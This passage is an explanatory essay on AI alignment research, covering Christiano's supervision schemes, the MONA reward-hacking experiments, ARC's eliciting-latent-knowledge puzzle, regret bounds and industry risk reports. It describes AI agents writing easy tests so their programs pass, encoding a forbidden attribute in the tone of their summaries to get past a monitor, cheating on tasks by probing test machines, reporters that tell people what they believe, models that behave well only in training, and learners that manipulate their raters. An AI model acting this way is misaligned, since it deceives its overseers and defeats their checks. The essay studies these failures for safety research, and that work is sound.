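Christiano's third problem is that an AI serving people might lose out to one that serves something simpler. The AI serving people may have to wait for them to tell it what they value, and promoting those values may be harder than gathering resources. The most effective ways to gain power may also involve terrible acts, such as starting a war. Christiano sets this last difficulty aside because people would have to coordinate to prevent such acts with or without AI.

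For the other two, Christiano describes a simple fallback strategy for the AI: acquire resources, do nothing really objectionable, keep the user safe, and eventually ask the user what to do with the resources. This is hardly more complicated than acquiring resources alone, and an AI could learn what counts as really objectionable from what people have already written. If Hugh scores properly, the learner should do at least as well as this strategy. Christiano concludes that human values won't be much of a handicap.

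The argument covers what an AI needs to know, but not whether training makes it act on that knowledge. Kouremetis also told the 22 models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution, then tried a harsher version that listed banned actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest instructions, and in four models an instruction increased the cheating. Some of the remaining cheating had shifted from web searches to probing the test's own computers.

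In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind test a training method that keeps an agent to plans people approve of, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. They divide reward hacking into hacks that take a single step and hacks that need several. In a several-step hack, each step may look harmless, and an early step may disable the checks on a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it maximises the discounted sum of rewards, so an action gets credit for the rewards that come later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, instead favours the action that maximises

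rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's current opinion of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program then passes enough of them to earn 0.6. Very easy tests also earn 0.9, because they are correct, and the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones (ignoring discounting), so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour easy tests. An overseer who also gave credit for thoroughness would push the agent towards good tests.

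Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training on three tasks, giving each the same rewards. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, and the third was a simple game on a grid.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Easy tests and poor programs that passed them | Programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
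| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's wording | To decide without it |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera with one block and score with both | To push in one block |

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent soon stopped triggering the monitor but kept scoring higher than should have been possible without information about nationality. Its summaries still conveyed nationality through their tone. For example, the summary for a Welsh applicant mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an English applicant with identical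 finances described the same income as leaving very little to spare.

MONA earned lower scores on the first two tasks, but the extra points would have come from cheating. Its more serious drawback is that it can hold back an agent that knows better than its overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for agents far beyond human ability and don't recommend it for today's systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

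They also found that the approval must not depend on results. In one version, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the approval was based on how that decision turned out. The agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. This counts against Christiano's suggestion that Hugh could score a plan after seeing how it works, at least for agents that take many steps.

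MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. The programming agent could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. MONA also does not stop an agent from persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one. Developers would still need Hugh's helpers for that, and would have to keep each step small enough for him to judge.

### Plans that nobody can understand

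The last problem troubled Christiano most. Hugh's approval protects people only if Hugh can tell a good plan from a bad one when given a detailed enough explanation. But an AI might think in concepts that have no counterpart in human thought, and good reasoning might depend on them.

Supervision may still work, because Hugh can sometimes check the process instead of the product, as with the picture of the horse. Christiano expected the most trouble when the AI doesn't clearly separate prediction from planning, so that its thinking contains no useful forecast that anyone could check except "This plan will be awesome."

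In what he calls the very worst case, four things are true at once:

- Nobody can understand the most productive plan.
- Nobody can understand the process that produced it.
- Nobody can tell in advance whether it is safe. People can only wait and see whether something hostile has taken over the scoring.
- No AI that works in a more understandable way can make the plan safe.

On the third condition, Christiano argues that a plan that merely killed everyone wouldn't undermine the training, because nobody would be left to give it a high score. But the learner has a reason to find a plan that replaces the people who score it with something that gives it the highest score. He thought the worst case was unlikely but had no compelling argument against it.

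*Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 ARC report, turns part of this problem into a puzzle. An AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has too many locks, sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some sequences protect the diamond. In others, a thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so people give them the same score. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently clever plan could fool them all.

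Yet the AI must in some sense know about the picture, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. The problem is how to get it to tell the owner. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without understanding all of it.

The obvious approach is to add a second part to the AI, a "reporter", which answers questions using the same internal calculations. People train the reporter on cases they fully understand, such as clumsy break-ins, and hope it will answer honestly about the others.

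But at least two reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the AI knows into plain language, and the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers are identical as long as people get the training cases right. When a picture covers the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond has gone, while the second answers that it is safe.

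ARC makes this precise by supposing that the AI and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which facts depend on which. The AI's net may include facts that the person's net lacks, such as the voltage on a particular wire. The honest reporter has to translate between the two nets, while the other reporter only has to copy the person's reasoning, which may well be easier to learn.

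Christiano's reply to Alfour has a gap. Training will make the supervisor share the planner's knowledge only if no other strategy scores as well, and telling people what they already believe may score just as well. It may score better when people make mistakes in training, because a supervisor that reports honestly loses points for correcting those mistakes.

ARC looks for training methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects a method if there is a single plausible story of how it could fail. A real network might still learn the honest translation, since it already has the knowledge and may only need to put it into words. But the loan experiment shows how easily training can produce text that only looks open to the people checking it, even when the text is in good English and the monitor reads all of it, as happened with the agent's summaries.

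### How much of today's safety comes from supervision?

AI companies now have to judge whether their own models might be acting against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July 2026, argues at length that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern how the company trains, tests and monitors them. The company rated the risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

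In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

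The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change their conclusions and the company removed nothing.

Christiano designed his methods for learners that know more than their supervisors. A safety case based on what a model can't yet do weakens with every improvement in the model, and by late 2026 nobody had shown that a safety case could rely on supervision instead.

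## Does a solution for one kind of ability carry over to the others?

Christiano had less confidence in his proposal for supervising learners than in his designs for question-answerers and predictors. But he thought a solution for learners would be far more useful, because it would carry over to almost every other kind of AI.

In *The state of the steering problem*, he gives a verdict on each design.

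| Ability | Christiano's verdict | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any precise question as well as a person can | A reasonable candidate solution | It is hard to test and hard to adapt to realistic abilities, and it depends on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations |
| Making very powerful predictions | Promising but unsatisfying | People can test it thoroughly and train it on the predictions that matter, but the predictor has to be very powerful |
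| Learning from rewards or scored examples | Superficially plausible | He had little idea whether it would really work |

His confidence falls as the assumptions become more realistic. He is most confident in a design for a box that nobody knows how to train, and least confident in a design for the kind of learner that developers already build. All three designs assume that a modest number of people are available to oversee the AI, so they wouldn't suit a machine that had to rebuild civilisation by itself after a disaster.

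### The chain of reductions

Christiano's claim about learners rests on two reductions, each of which turns one ability into another.

1. **From any powerful AI to a reinforcement learner.** An AI that performs well across many real environments should also perform well in a series of separate episodes with a reward at the end of each. For example, someone with a good question-answerer could ask it, in every episode, which action would earn the most.
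2. **From a reinforcement learner to a scored predictor.** This is the special case in which each episode consists of a single scored answer.

The scheme in which Hugh scores answers with the learner's help needs only a scored predictor, so if it works, anyone with a powerful AI of any kind could use it.

The question-answering design is more like the second recipe. It needs a box that can judge what a person would conclude after an enormously long deliberation, and nobody can score a learner on that. Training on questions that people can answer wouldn't solve this because, as with the SmartVault's reporter, a learner that gives people's own answers would score as well as one that gives the true answers. *Online guarantees and AI control* points out that without examples to tell the two apart, people can't even test which one they have.

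The predictor design fails to carry over for a different reason. People can turn a learner into a predictor by scoring its predictions, but the resulting predictor may be too weak. A learner that only matches Hugh predicts about as well as Hugh does. Considered judgment needs a predictor that can immediately predict what Hugh would write after two days of work, and Hugh himself might not know until he had done it.

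### What a small regret allows

A reduction carries over only the learner's guarantee of low regret, which is the total payoff it loses compared with a fixed reference policy. Suppose payoffs run from −1 to 1, the reference policy always gets 1, and the learner's regret is 1,000 over a million episodes. The average loss is only 0.001 per episode, but a total failure loses 2, so the learner could fail completely 500 times. If only 500 episodes really matter, it could fail at every one of them and perform perfectly on the rest.

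The problem is worse when people score only some of the decisions. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano points out that a learner can't correct a mistake until someone penalises it. If people review 1% of its decisions at random, 500 penalised failures correspond to about 50,000 failures in total. If developers train a system for a month and then release a fixed version, the guarantee doesn't limit its later failures.

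He shows what this does to his own scheme with a question about prime numbers. Hugh asks whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. There are 1,007, so the answer is "odd", but the learner wrongly counts 1 as prime and answers "even". To check, Hugh asks the same question about the numbers up to 4,000 and those from 4,001 to 8,000. The learner answers "odd" to both, which is consistent with an even total, so Hugh gives the original answer a high score. The system then picks one half at random, splits it in the same way, and continues until it reaches a single number that Hugh can check by hand.

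Hugh finds the mistake only if this path ends at the number 1, which happens about once in 8,000 reviews. If he reviews 1% of the answers, the learner will give the wrong total about 800,000 times, on average, before it learns that 1 isn't prime. Christiano concluded that errors like this completely compromise the scheme. The scheme needs a way to direct reviews to where the learner is most likely to be wrong.

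Penalizing disasters much more heavily does not solve the problem for standard algorithms. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* considers payoffs as low as about −10²⁰ and finds that the regret of these algorithms grows by an unacceptable factor. In the example above, the penalty for a disaster would be 5 × 10¹⁹ times as large, but the permitted regret would grow by the same factor, so the learner could still cause 500 disasters.

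In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI aim for systems that make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. Low regret doesn't guarantee this, however long the learner trains.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* suggests adding a step before each episode, in which the system searches every possible situation for one where the learner would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, it trains the learner on it with a reward of −1 and searches again, until it finds none. This works if the learner is competent and some policy can always avoid catastrophe, but there are far too many situations to search. Even 100 yes/no observations can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. Christiano therefore considers training a second AI to look for the dangerous situations, though he doesn't think this would be enough alone.

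The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains how a system could pass such a search and still fail. Users might try something the search missed, or look for dangerous inputs with more resources than the developers had. An intelligent system might also avoid misbehaving when it suspects it is in training. If a model fails once in a billion uses, ten million random tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing, but a trillion uses would produce about a thousand failures. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants a way to estimate how often such failures occur, even when nobody can find an example.

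### Goals, copies and costs

The contract also doesn't cover why a learner scores well. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve problems, such as how to hunt big game, by allowing them one child per solution. These humans would come to care about many things besides solving problems. If they learned that the aliens were using their answers in the outside world, they might give a wrong answer on purpose to escape. Similarly, a search for high-scoring models might select one that scores well only because doing so helps it survive.

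Christiano proposes continuing to train the learner. Each time a model with its own goals gives a bad answer to further them, training favors a model that simply does the task. This limits how often the learner can misbehave, provided that the search can find an honest model, but it could still do so at the worst moment. Christiano would have been satisfied to reduce AI control to building learners with intuitive formal guarantees, though he acknowledged that building them might be the hardest part.

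A reduction can also change what a learner has an incentive to do. Suppose a user would rate an Italian restaurant 0.7 and a Thai one 0.6, but would raise the Thai rating to 0.9 after reading a glowing recommendation. A learner that treats the ratings as fixed recommends the Italian restaurant. One that accounts for how its recommendation will affect the ratings recommends the Thai one and praises it. *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes these two guarantees, and Christiano thinks the one with fixed ratings is probably more useful for AI control. Someone who builds a scored predictor out of a reinforcement learner needs to check which guarantee it has, because a learner of the second kind can be excellent at earning rewards and still have an incentive to manipulate the person scoring it.

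Regret doesn't depend on when failures happen, either. If 500 copies of a learner each run a regional power grid, all 500 could fail in the same minute without exceeding the limit on regret. Extra safeguards help only if they don't all fail together, which is why *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven kinds of failure. If three checks each miss 10% of bad plans, one bad plan in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten gets past when they all miss the same plans. Hugh's scheme is especially prone to this problem because the same learner proposes answers, criticises them and replies to his questions.

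Finally, the conversion can require much more training. Suppose a door has one of 1,024 possible codes. A predictor that sees the correct code after its first guess makes at most one mistake. A reinforcement learner that finds out only whether its own guess worked may fail 1,023 times. More generally, Christiano says that regret for prediction grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies compared, while regret for reinforcement learning typically grows in proportion to the number itself. For a million strategies, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

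### Starting from the AI that exists

Christiano later looked for scalable methods, which keep working as AI improves, and relied less on idealised abilities. In *Research directions in AI control*, he wanted to work with existing AI techniques while "minimizing speculation about future developments".

The reward button isn't scalable, because a more capable party planner is also better at making a bad party look good. Copying a human driver fails more safely, since the car only falls behind cars that learn to drive by pursuing a goal. A scalable method has to avoid both problems.

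Scalability also depends on the kind of progress people expect. According to *Scalable AI control*, there is "no unified spectrum" of capability along which AI advances. Christiano started with simple kinds of progress, such as faster computers and better ways of searching for a high-scoring model. Researchers can ask whether their method would still be safe in the extreme case, where the system finds the output with the highest possible reward. He would accept a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that needed a fixed amount of extra work. He wouldn't call a method scalable if it needed a new idea each time AI improved.

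For this exercise he assumed that reinforcement learning, broadly defined, would remain a dominant method and that nobody would get better at designing rewards. He thought the first assumption was plausible but unlikely and the second implausible, but he made them to find problems, not to predict the future. The first has held up better than he expected, since reinforcement learning is now central to training AI agents.

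### A different problem for each AI

The slides for a 2017 talk, also called *Scalable AI control*, describe the goal in more detail. Researchers start with a benchmark AI, which is whatever system works best, and use the same ingredients to build an aligned version. This version should be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and stay aligned as the ingredients improve. Christiano calls this a "different problem for each possible AI". He intended his method of repeatedly combining a person with an AI to provide the aligned version of a model-free reinforcement learner, and he listed anything beyond that as further work.

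This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that solving the learner case would solve nearly all the others. If every AI can serve as a learner, it is unclear why each one would need its own solution.

The most likely explanation is that a reduction can preserve safety without preserving efficiency. Suppose a company has an AI that can examine the door's lock and work out the code. The company could treat this AI as a reinforcement learner, score its guesses and apply a safe method designed for learners. But if that method uses only the scores and not the AI's ability to examine locks, the safe version may need hundreds of attempts, while a competitor that uses the AI directly will open the door on the first try.

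The steering problem requires a system that is efficient as well as aligned, so the earlier claim holds only if the conversion adds little overhead. According to the slides, if alignment makes a system much less effective, developers have an incentive to skimp on it, and unaligned AI will gain influence. People would then need laws or political agreements to prevent this, and the further aligned systems lagged behind, the harder that would be.

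A solution for learners would still be a very good start, because it would give every developer a safe design to fall back on and improve on. But making that design competitive might take more work for each new kind of AI.

### Would work on today's AI help with tomorrow's?

Christiano and MIRI disagreed about a similar question, whether solutions for present AI techniques would carry over to future ones. They agreed on the standard a solution should meet. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI cite Christiano's argument about scaling and reject any solution that depends on an AI failing to discover some fact or strategy. But MIRI also put considerable effort into a general theory of how intelligent systems should reason, partly because future AI might work very differently.

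In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano accepted that this is a serious argument. He thought powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive soon or be closely related to the techniques of the time. Theoretical work can also take many years because each step depends on the last, and few people were doing it. On balance, he still favoured working on present techniques because researchers can run experiments on them and reason about specific designs. If powerful AI arrives soon, this work will be needed quickly. If it takes decades, a larger and better-informed community will have time to redo most of what anyone does now. Any theory of future AI also relies on guesses about what that AI will be like.

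Some people objected that researchers who had followed this advice in the past would have worked on controlling expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. They argued that this work would be of little use today because modern AI learns from data. Christiano replied that it still sounded like a good choice. He thought 10% would have been a rather low estimate, at the time, of the chance that rule-based AI would far surpass people, and that even 10% was enough to justify preparing for it. Ten years of work in the 1970s would have been extremely valuable if the problem had become urgent in the 1980s, whereas a ten-year delay in developing theory seemed to him easy to make up later. He suspected that other disagreements lay behind this one but couldn't identify them.

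Christiano made the argument more sharply in an exchange with Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018. He said that work on decision theory and similar subjects looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties", since most of the problems with his approach would also affect one based on MIRI's theories. He thought those theories might help more if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, but he considered that a very serious handicap. He wasn't sure whether trying to build human-level AI before Google without large-scale machine learning was more promising than trying to solve one of the most famous open problems in computer science.

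Christiano also wanted to settle some of the dispute by experiment. Yudkowsky had asked how a large group of agents could invent an advanced method for training neural networks if each agent worked for one day and could learn only basic algebra in that time. Christiano suggested testing the idea on simpler tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. But he first needed to know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider equally hard for such a group. Even a successful test would not show whether the result held for much more capable agents, which was the kind of transfer they disagreed about.

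Since then, the dispute has shifted from whether present techniques will last to whether anyone can make them safe. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in a 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". They therefore take seriously the possibility that such techniques could produce superintelligence. This supports Christiano's choice of what to study, but not his hope of finding a solution.

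Paul Christiano's iterated amplification could be useful even if it isn't a complete solution. He argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that it probably shares subproblems with whatever matters later. One plausible example is judging a plan too complex for any person to check, a problem that arises whether the plan comes from an oracle, a predictor or a learner.
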